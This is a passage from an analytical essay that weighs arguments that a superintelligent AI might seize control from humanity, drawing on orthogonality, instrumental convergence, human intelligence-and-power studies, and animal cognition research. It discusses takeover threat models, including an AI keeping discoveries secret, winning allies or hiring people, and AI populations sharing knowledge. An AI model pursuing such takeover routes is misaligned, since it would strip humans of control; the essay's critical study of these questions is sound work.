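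Häggström admits that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all of it is true, the paperclip machine will eventually abandon paperclips. He also concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is false if the Tall Order is true.

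Even the Tall Order might not protect people. Bostrom discussed the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a moral machine would have reason to turn human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. For example, suppose the risk would be 10 per cent if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. Someone who thinks the Tall Order has a 20 per cent chance of being true should estimate the risk at 8 per cent.

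Müller and Cannon had anticipated part of this. They consider an AI that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it, and object that proponents would have to defend this possibility and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That is a fair point about the thesis, but it doesn't refute the conclusion, because proponents could still argue for it from this different premise.

### Can one meaning serve throughout?

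General competence can serve in both premises if proponents state them a little more modestly:

1. Developers may build an AI with far more general competence than humanity, and people might be unable to control it.
2. General competence does not guarantee goals that are compatible with human control.
3. Therefore such an AI might take control from humanity against its will.

Some proponents have moved towards this wording. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, concedes that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead, though it goes on using the old term. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

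The variety of human goals is some evidence for the second premise. Highly competent people have devoted their lives to proving theorems, getting rich, reaching nirvana and conquering their neighbours, and reflecting on their goals has not led them to agree. Much more competent minds might still agree. Häggström mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, that reflection leads to one of a limited number of final goals. Developers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's goals, and would have to make sure that it started close to a good one.

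*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, denies that intelligence and values are separate. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence that evolved is "inherently value-laden". This may well be true of animals, but it implies only that an intelligent being will have some values, which need not be kind. A machine that valued its own survival as animals do would be less reassuring than one that did not.

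So the argument doesn't depend on a double meaning, and Müller and Cannon's charge of invalidity fails against the modest version. But as their paper makes clear, that version concludes only that takeover might happen, which is compatible with a very small probability. To show that takeover is likely, proponents usually add instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reports that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formal argument for this claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the takeover argument.

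Amodei has a related doubt, although he thinks takeover is a real danger. He says that AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, rather than pursuing one narrow goal as the theory assumes. He worries more about models developing destructive behaviour in ways nobody predicted.

### From exams and code to statecraft

Proponents can use the broad meaning consistently in their premises and still rely on evidence about the narrow one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper from April 2026, lists five tests that researchers typically use as evidence for or against general intelligence in language models. All five measure academic ability: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short programming tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems).

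In his 2026 essay, Amodei moves from evidence of this kind to a much wider conclusion in a few sentences. He writes that AI systems get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". His examples are mathematics, coding, biology, finance, physics and "a variety of agentic tasks", in which the AI carries out work instead of just answering questions. He says that if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. He then includes statecraft among the things the country of geniuses can do.

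Amodei's evidence is broader than exam results because it includes agentic tasks. But political skill is hard to measure, and he cites no scores for it, so he has no trend to extend. The difficulty of measuring it may also slow its development. Developers can test a program within seconds and use the result to train the next model, whereas a political coalition may take years to succeed or collapse, and historians will still disagree about whose skill was responsible.

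Amodei could answer that AI systems will develop social and practical skills along with academic ability, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of persuasion and intrigue. Tests of those skills could support or weaken this prediction.

He could also argue that a takeover would not need statecraft. His list of ways to dominate the world includes superior weapons, cyber operations and manufacturing as well as influence operations, and evidence about coding is directly relevant to cyber operations. An AI with little social skill might therefore still be dangerous. But if proponents argued this, it would not help them to point out that charisma comes from the brain, and they would have to answer the critics who say that a brilliant mind still needs factories and laboratories.

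## Does academic ability bring power among humans?

Psychologists and economists have tested the saying that nerds don't run the world by comparing people's scores on tests of academic ability with who becomes a leader, an executive, a politician or a high earner. People with higher scores get more power on average, but the relationship is weak. Most people with power are fairly clever, but very few are among the cleverest.

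### Leaders and employees

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined the results of 151 samples from 96 sources. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was equally strong whether studies judged leaders by objective measures or by people's ratings. In the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), Judge says that intelligence helps a leader but "in and of itself is not enough".

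The figure rises to 0.27 after a correction for range restriction. Candidates for leadership have usually already passed exams and job interviews, so they differ less in ability than the whole population, which makes ability look less important. If ability and success correlated at 0.3 in the population, a researcher who studied only the more able half would find a correlation of about 0.19.

Psychologists disagree about how much to correct for range restriction. For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier reviewers had corrected too much, because many of the original studies tested people who already had the job, and range restriction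 in such studies is usually small. They put the correlation at 0.31. Both estimates are for job performance rather than power, though promotion often depends on performance.

Ability may also help leaders only up to a point. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, predicted that the most highly rated leaders would be about 1.2 standard deviations cleverer than their groups. That is an IQ of 118 in a group averaging 100, or 133 in a group averaging 115. One reason they give is that a much cleverer leader may offer solutions that are too sophisticated for the followers.

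Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies, according to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* Leadership ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120. The British Psychological Society reports that above 128, higher intelligence was clearly associated with less effective leadership. The cleverest managers did not use harmful methods more often, as the researchers had expected, but they used good ones less.

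The study of 379 managers is weak evidence that very high intelligence makes people worse leaders. In a random sample of that size, only about a dozen people would have an IQ above 128, although there were presumably more among managers. The study also relied mainly on subordinates' opinions of their managers, as the University of Lausanne points out. Antonakis expects very clever leaders to do better in strategic roles, where people judge them by results.

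The way companies choose managers could also produce the decline. Suppose applicants score from 1 to 4 on both ability and charm, all sixteen combinations are equally common, and a company promotes anyone whose total is at least 6. Ability and charm are unrelated among the applicants, but the promoted people who score 2 on ability all score 4 on charm, while those who score 4 on ability average 3. Followers would then find the cleverest managers less charming, even though being clever had not made anyone less charming.

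### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Suppose that academic ability and power both follow the bell curve and correlate at 0.3. Then, with both measured in standard deviations from the average:

average ability of people at a given level of power = 0.3 × power

About one person in 32,000 is 4 standard deviations or more above the average in power. People at that level average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average in ability, which is an IQ of 118. The standard deviation of ability within this group is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. So about 20 per cent of them have an IQ above 130, compared with 2 per cent of the population, and about 10 per cent are below average in ability. Only about one in 600 is also 4 standard deviations or more above the average in ability, which is an IQ of at least 160.

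The table shows the same calculation for other correlations. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the cleverer one is also the more powerful.

| Correlation | Average IQ at +4 in power | Share of them with IQ above 130 | Chance that the cleverer of two people is more powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 112 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 118 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 130 | 50% | 67% |
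| 0.8 | 148 | 98% | 80% |

The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest because there are so few very clever people. For every person with an IQ above 160, there are about 2,000 with an IQ between 115 and 120. If IQ and power have a correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 160 is about fifty times as likely as a random person to be four standard deviations above average in power, but the chance is still only one in 600. On average, people with an IQ of 160 are 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in power, ahead of 88 per cent of the population, and a professor could easily have that much power.

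Chollet observes that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. We would expect this even if academic ability gave everyone a modest advantage, so the absence of geniuses from high office does not show that ability is useless. But the advantage is modest, because a correlation of 0.3 means that differences in ability account for only 9 per cent of the variation in power (0.3 squared). Personality, family, luck and everything else account for the rest.

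### Swedish executives and politicians

The best evidence about people with real power comes from Sweden, where the military used to test nearly every man at about age 18. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and gave higher marks for independence, initiative, emotional stability and taking responsibility. Because the men took the tests before their careers began, their later success cannot have raised their scores.

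Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these results with company records. Their data covered 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 were chief executives at some time between 2004 and 2010. The table compares the median chief executive of a large company (more than about $1.3 billion in assets) with the population.

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
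| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Psychologist's interview | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

A cognitive ability score above 83 per cent of the population corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives scored in the top 5 per cent. Yudkowsky's imaginary billionaire, with an IQ of 120, was therefore slightly cleverer than a typical real chief executive. The figures also fit the calculation above. An income above 99.9 per cent of the population is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and if income and ability had a correlation of 0.31, people with that income would average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in ability, as the chief executives did.

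Cognitive ability mattered more than height in determining which Swedish men became chief executives, contrary to Patel's guess that extreme power may correlate less with abstract reasoning than with height. Adams and colleagues worked out how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, and gave the interview a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. An extra centimetre of height raised a man's chance about as much as 0.9 extra IQ points.

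This gives proponents some support, because general competence includes social and practical skills, and powerful people look more exceptional when researchers measure some of those skills too. But even the combined score leaves most of their success unexplained. About 60,000 men had a higher combined score than the median large-company chief executive. Many of them may not have wanted the job, since clever people often prefer medicine or research. Still, about 18,000 were pursuing careers in management, more than a hundred times the number who ran large companies.

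By these figures, there were about 145 such chief executives. If companies had appointed the highest scorers, all 145 would have come from roughly the top 0.01 per cent of the population. The companies must have looked for something else, found it hard to recognise the best candidates, or chosen partly by luck. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

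Founding or inheriting a family firm is one way to get power without scoring especially well. Founders and heirs of these firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of other companies. Heirs owe their position partly to their parents, and founders may have had talents that the military did not test.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the Swedish tests to study municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians scored higher than the people they represented on both the cognitive test and the psychologists' rating of leadership ability. Family background did not fully explain this advantage.

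These studies cover company directors and elected politicians in a peaceful democracy. They provide little evidence about how someone becomes a dictator or the leader of a great power, and there are too few such people to study with the same statistical methods.

### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

Money is a source of power, and tax records cover nearly everyone, so researchers can see whether the relationship between ability and income changes among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Better-paid men generally scored higher. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower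 than the men just below them.

There is a similar but weaker pattern for prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. This is compatible with the results for politicians, since a member of parliament is probably cleverer than the average voter but not necessarily cleverer than an accountant.

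The University of Amsterdam (2023) warned that the study covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden, and that the results might differ elsewhere. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau among more than 300,000 Finnish men and did not find it. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries looked very similar. Within the top tenth, ability levelled off in Sweden but rose more steeply with earnings in Finland than it did lower down. Among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, 29 per cent were in the highest of the military's nine ability bands. The military designed that band to hold about 4 per cent of test takers, although it held more by then because scores had risen.

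*Steeper at the Top*, a later and larger comparison by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, found the same pattern in Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the main results, from more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent. If the relationship were a straight line, the two gaps would be equal. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

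Nobody has explained why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that Finland and Sweden may separate wages from investment income differently, or that more of Sweden's future high earners made little effort on the test. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that cognitive ability predicted Swedish men's capital income nearly three times as strongly as their earnings from work. An extra standard deviation of ability went with roughly 20 per cent higher earnings and, among men who had any capital income, 80 per cent more of it. A study of wages alone would miss some of the financial advantage of higher ability. But Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference to the Finnish results, so differences in how researchers count income may not fully explain the gap.

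In all three countries, top earners average roughly one standard deviation above the middle in ability, so the disagreement is only about whether ability keeps rising with earnings near the top. Marginal Revolution presents the Finnish and Norwegian results as similar to a claim in the book *Talent*, that the very top performers in virtually any field are "extremely smart". One standard deviation is not extreme, since about one person in six is at least that clever. But the claim might still be true of the very top performers, who are a much smaller group than the top 1 per cent of earners.

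High pay can also be a poor guide to what people contribute. Wages in finance rose extraordinarily over several decades, but Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence that people in finance had become more talented, either on average or at the top. The pay of the chief executives studied by Adams and colleagues is similarly hard to explain. They earned about twelve times as much as the general population, and would still have earned nearly ten times as much if their three traits had been average.

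### Yudkowsky's account of executives

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky describes how meeting powerful people gave him a high opinion of them. He had expected venture capitalists to be "fools in business suits", and was shocked when the investor Steve Jurvetson used detailed knowledge of biology to take apart a bad analogy. He later attended a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. He says they understood difficult subjects faster than other people, made fewer mistakes and accepted suggestions more readily. He concluded that executives do not get to the top merely through charisma and flattery.

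Yudkowsky guesses that what makes an executive is "functioning without recourse", which means getting things done with nobody above you to check your work or take over if you fail. This is part of general competence, but an IQ test would hardly measure it. It is closer to the responsibility and independence that the Swedish psychologists rated in their interviews, which predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. So Yudkowsky may have been right that the people he met were unusually able, even though chief executives are not exceptional in academic ability.

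He admits that his sample was "extremely biased", because the organisers were the sort of people who would invite him. The few members of Congress he had met impressed him less than the best investors and hedge-fund traders did.

Readers also objected that companies tend to choose chief executives who seem clever, because the job requires inspiring people and winning them over, and that Yudkowsky was judging them by how clever they seemed. Judge and colleagues' review supports this objection. It found that intelligence as perceived by other people correlated more strongly with leadership than intelligence as measured by written tests. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average. He wrote that something besides competence must have been involved, unless height goes with intelligence.

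### The chimpanzee and the hedge fund

Yudkowsky could accept all these correlations and still believe that a superintelligence would be extremely powerful, because the correlations cover only differences among humans. He made this point with his question about paying a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Nobody would hire one, even though studies of fund managers might well find that IQ makes little difference to their results.

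A correlation depends on how much the people in a study differ. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who scores the most points, because they are nearly all tall. It would be a much better predictor if the teams included children. If ability in the calculation above varied ten times as widely, while each extra unit of ability still brought the same amount of power and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.95. The weak relationship among humans could therefore result from how similar humans are, as Yudkowsky believes.

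But that calculation assumes that each extra unit of ability keeps bringing the same amount of power, which critics such as Davis doubt. The chimpanzee example shows only that a fund manager needs some minimum of ability. A lawyer has to be able to read, but one who reads ten times faster than her colleagues will not win ten times as many cases. The near absence of low scorers among top Finnish and Norwegian earners also suggests a minimum, but it doesn't show how much a mind far above the human range would gain.

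If we extend the line anyway, a machine 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability would average 6 standard deviations above it in power. About one person in a billion is that powerful, so the machine would be comparable to the eight or so most powerful people alive. That would be alarming, but none of those people has taken over the world. If the relationship gets steeper, as it does among top earners in Finland and Norway, the machine would be more powerful. If it levels off, as in Sweden, the machine might be no more powerful than a successful professional.

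None of these predictions deserves much confidence, because no one in the studies was anywhere near 20 standard deviations above the average. Proponents who expect the line to continue or steepen need evidence from outside the human range, as do critics who expect it to flatten. Comparing species covers a wider range, but chimpanzees may have less power than humans partly because they lack language, schools and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

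## Did humans come to dominate other animals through intelligence or through culture?

The comparison between species covers a much wider range of ability than any study of people, and proponents rest the broad meaning of intelligence on it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they contrast humans with mice. Written out in full, the argument from animals to AI is:

1. Humans have far more general competence than any other animal.
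2. Humans have far more power than any other animal.
3. The gap in competence explains the gap in power.
4. A similarly large gap between a machine and humans would have a similar effect.
5. A superintelligence would therefore have power over humans much as humans have power over chimpanzees.

Few people dispute the first two steps. On the rival account, step 3 leaves out culture, the knowledge and customs that people learn from one another. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, points out that ten thousand years ago the height of chimpanzee culture was using twigs to extract termites, and that it still is. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in less than ten thousand years.

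*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a blog post, finds the comparison with chimpanzees compelling but objects that it is a sample of one. Other pairs of species give less support to the idea that the more intelligent species dominates. Leopards kill and eat chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are surely cleverer. If intelligence decides which species dominates only when one of them is human, perhaps humans crossed some threshold that other animals have not reached. Step 4 would then need a reason to expect another threshold above us.

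### Modern brains without modern power

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, disputes step 3 in his online book *Better without AI* (2023). He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the Industrial Revolution.

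The dates mostly support Chapman. The oldest fossils usually assigned to our species are about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people lived without farms for about 96 per cent of the species' history. But he exaggerates how weak they were. Long before farming, people had fire, sewn clothing and boats. They had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa.

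The last three centuries are harder to explain by intelligence. Human brains can't have evolved much in a dozen generations, yet people went from the first steam engines to hydrogen bombs. Brains that stayed much the same can't explain that change, though they may have been necessary for it. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn science and mathematics, but could not learn either without a surrounding culture able to teach them.

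### The explorers who starved

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate the globe because groups of people learn from one another over generations, not because of innate intelligence. Some of his evidence comes from European explorers who got lost. Holmes (2016), in a magazine profile of Henrich, retells the story of Sir John Franklin, who sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his two ships in the Canadian Arctic, and he died there along with 128 officers and crew. The men were mostly young and healthy and had the latest European equipment. They starved near a bay whose local name means "lots of fat", in country where the Inuit had lived comfortably for generations. The Inuit knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps, which Franklin's men did not work out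 in three years.

Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia but died on the way back in 1861. In slides for a lecture with the same title as his book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) notes that they could not fish or hunt at Cooper Creek, though they lived for a time on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern. Their companion John King survived. In a review of the book, Kay (2018) attributes King's survival to making contact with the people who lived there.

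The explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so a difference in innate intelligence can't explain why only one group survived. Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test, because the land may not have been able to feed 129 men arriving at once. Comparing people with the same kind of brain also can't show how much brains matter. Testing that would require keeping the culture the same and changing the brain, for example by having Inuit teach a chimpanzee.

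Henrich also describes useful customs that none of their followers understand. Peoples of the Amazon remove the cyanide from manioc roots by scraping, grating, soaking and boiling them, then leaving them for two days. Few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because everyone follows the custom. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm in the long run. So a clever cook who stopped as soon as the roots tasted fine would slowly poison the family.

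Henrich's book includes a simple model of why connections between people can matter more than their ability. Geniuses have a one-in-ten chance of working out some invention alone, and Butterflies a one-in-a-thousand chance. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, and each Butterfly has ten. A friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. If p is the share of the population that has the invention once things settle down, then:

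Geniuses: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, so p is about 18 per cent

Butterflies: p = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5p)^10, so p is about 99.9 per cent

The Butterflies do far better, although the Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive. The result depends on the Butterflies having some chance of making the invention and some ability to copy it. If they had no chance of inventing it, no number of friends would help, and a proponent can say that chimpanzees likewise have no chance of inventing nuclear reactors.

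Two historical cases fit the model, though neither proves it. Rising seas cut the Aboriginal Tasmanians off from mainland Australia, and in Henrich's account they gradually lost bone tools, fishing and fitted clothing. He also suspects that Neanderthals died out because they lived in small, scattered groups, even though their large brains may have made them slightly cleverer than our ancestors. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, however, and we can't test Neanderthals directly.

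### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, directly compared the abilities of humans and apes. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. Under their rival "cultural intelligence hypothesis", humans evolved special skills for communicating with others, learning from them and understanding what they think, and use these skills to learn everything else from their culture. If so, children too young for school should beat apes at social tasks but not at physical ones.

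They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived at sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
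| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the general intelligence hypothesis.

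A single task, copying a demonstrated solution, accounts for about two-thirds of the 38-point gap between children and chimpanzees in the overall social score. That score is the average of three scales, and the copying task makes up one whole scale, with only three trials. This fits Henrich's view that copying is what humans do best, but it is weaker evidence that humans are better at social thinking in general.

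Herrmann and colleagues raise another possibility. The children also beat the apes at three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so humans may be better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to the general intelligence that proponents have in mind.

The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, an age when the human brain still has a lot of growing to do. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but the experiment can't show how much of this advantage comes from culture and how much from a fully developed brain.

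### Criticism and later tests

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that this experiment and eight similar ones compared apes and children unfairly, because the two groups differed in test setting, relevant experience, selection, procedure and age as well as species. The children had grown up with adults who pointed at things, so they had in effect practised for some of the tasks. In an earlier experiment on pointing, children did better than apes on average, but two apes raised by people in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children.

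Their point about experience is good, although two apes is a small sample. Their point about setting is weaker here. Leavens and colleagues complain that experimenters tested apes through bars or mesh, but Herrmann and colleagues put a Plexiglas window between the experimenter and the children, and did the same for some of the apes. If a barrier had hindered the apes, it should also have lowered their scores on the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children.

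Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to parrots and, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, to ten more primate species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports results for 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The chimpanzees did better than the macaques at spatial understanding and tool use, but not at any of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh a small fraction of a chimpanzee's.

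Schmitt and colleagues think their results cast doubt on any simple link between brain size and ability and, on the face of it, support the idea that social intelligence evolved unusually fast in humans. But they warn that the test battery was designed around human skills and may underrate other animals and the differences between them. If it barely separates macaques from chimpanzees, its failure to separate chimpanzees from toddlers on physical tasks is weaker evidence about general intelligence.

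Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs beat chimpanzees at social tasks and lose to them at physical ones. Dogs have not built a civilisation, so skill at reading human cues is not enough to build one. Humans seem to have a ratchet, in which each generation keeps what it learned from the last and adds to it. Apes have some culture, and *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* argues that young orangutans need it to learn what to eat. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence that chimpanzees have ratcheted their technology beyond tools with three parts.

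### Culture needs a brain

Proponents can reply that the capacity for culture is a product of the brain. A chimpanzee raised in a human home hears the same language and sees the same tools as the children but does not develop the same skills. Henrich would agree. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), he holds that cultural capacities are a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. When he calls intelligence overrated, he means the ability to work things out alone. Learning from others is part of intelligence in the broad sense of general competence, because it helps people achieve all kinds of goals.

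Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "intelligence" means, and Bostrom already argues that better brains gave humans power by letting knowledge accumulate. But even if intelligence includes the capacity for culture, it doesn't include the knowledge that culture accumulates. A modern engineer and a hunter of 50,000 years ago may have equally good brains, and most of the difference in what they can build comes from knowledge they got from other people.

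The second reply is that AI systems already have our culture. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person needs a long childhood to absorb even a little of this, and each generation has to start again, but a developer can copy a trained model with everything it has learned. If human power comes from culture, these are considerable advantages, and the culture argument gives us reason to worry about AI even though it was meant to reassure.

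However, written knowledge has gaps. Kay mentions that Franklin's expedition had a well-stocked library, but it did not save anyone. Much of what a seal hunter, surgeon or chip engineer knows has never been written down, so a machine would have to learn it by watching, asking or trying.

### What each account predicts

Suppose, for illustration, that power equals individual ability multiplied by accumulated knowledge. If chimpanzees score 1 on each, and humans score 3 on ability and 1,000 on knowledge, then humans are 3,000 times as powerful as chimpanzees. An AI with the same knowledge as humans and three times their ability, the same ability ratio as between humans and chimpanzees, would be only three times as powerful as humans.

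If individual ability had produced most of the gap between the species, with a factor of 1,000 from ability and 3 from knowledge, the same reasoning would make the AI 1,000 times as powerful as humans. The two accounts therefore imply the same gap between humans and chimpanzees but very different gaps between AI and humans. On the culture account, the AI would need to build up knowledge that humans do not share before its advantage over us could match ours over chimpanzees.

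An AI would find it harder to keep a technological lead over humans than humans did over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees cannot learn metalworking from us, but people could study an AI's inventions and use many of them. To stay ahead, the AI would have to keep its discoveries secret, make them faster than people could follow, or make ones that people could not understand. A mind well above the human level might manage any of these, but the comparison with apes doesn't show that it would.

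The comparison also doesn't support a claim about one AI acting alone. A single unarmed person in a forest could not overpower a group of chimpanzees. Humans gained power over chimpanzees as a population, over thousands of years, using tools that no individual could have invented. They didn't plan to, since most of the people who cleared the forests wanted timber and farmland and were not hostile to apes.

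The comparison applies better to a large population of AI systems that share what they learn. Such systems could combine the Geniuses' inventiveness with more connections than the Butterflies had. Their gain would depend on how much they differ from one another. If one system has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of fifty systems succeeds in independent attempts is 99.5 per cent, and it can then pass the solution to the rest. Fifty copies that all make the same mistakes still have a 10 per cent chance. Even a varied population would have to cooperate, at least by sharing discoveries, and would need time for any experiments that the written record cannot replace.

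## Do academic, practical and social skills come together in AI systems?

General competence consists of many skills, and a machine might acquire only some of them. One with superhuman academic ability would not automatically have practical and social skills too. This matters because a takeover would probably require several skills at once. Suppose a plan has five stages, and an AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing each of four stages but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the one that requires winning allies. Its average chance per stage is 80 per cent, but its chance of completing all five is 0.99⁴ × 0.05, or about 5 per cent. An AI could sometimes get round a missing skill, for example by hiring people who have it.

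### Is there one quantity to have more of?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so calling a machine "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Social and practical skills do not always go together in animals either. An approving comment in *The New Atlantis* on Kelly's essay contrasts dogs, which are good at reading people, with crows, which are good at using tools.

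Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but he thinks no single machine will do everything better than we do. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This is less reassuring than he intends, because a tank would defeat an unarmed person even though it cannot climb a ladder or thread a needle.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. This is almost the same as the proponents' definition, and it covers more than academic ability. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining performance across them into one score is arbitrary. Equally plausible weights could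 give a very different result, as happens when the reference machine changes in Legg and Hutter's formula.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, poor at others, and liable to make mistakes that few people would make. They think both sides should draw fewer conclusions from single tests. A ridiculous mistake does not prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. A high IQ score does not prove that a machine has broad abilities either, as Bostrom also pointed out.

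Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this criticism. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page of their online supplement that cites Davis's review as an example of it, they answer no and grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they add that humans still far outclass chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* they imagine a brother who composes better music and a sister who writes better novels, so that nobody can say which is smarter. If the sister were better at two thousand things and the brother at only one, they argue, it would be silly to insist that the siblings were equally smart.

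This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it does not show that an AI will have the skills a takeover needs. The two thousand things might all be kinds of mathematics and programming, and the one exception might be winning allies. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will eventually surpass humans at "skills of immense practical importance", and tests of people and of AI systems can make that prediction more or less plausible.

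### Practical intelligence in people

People's scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, as David Ilić and Gilles Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). But these tests mostly measure academic ability, and psychologists disagree about whether practical ability is separate from it.

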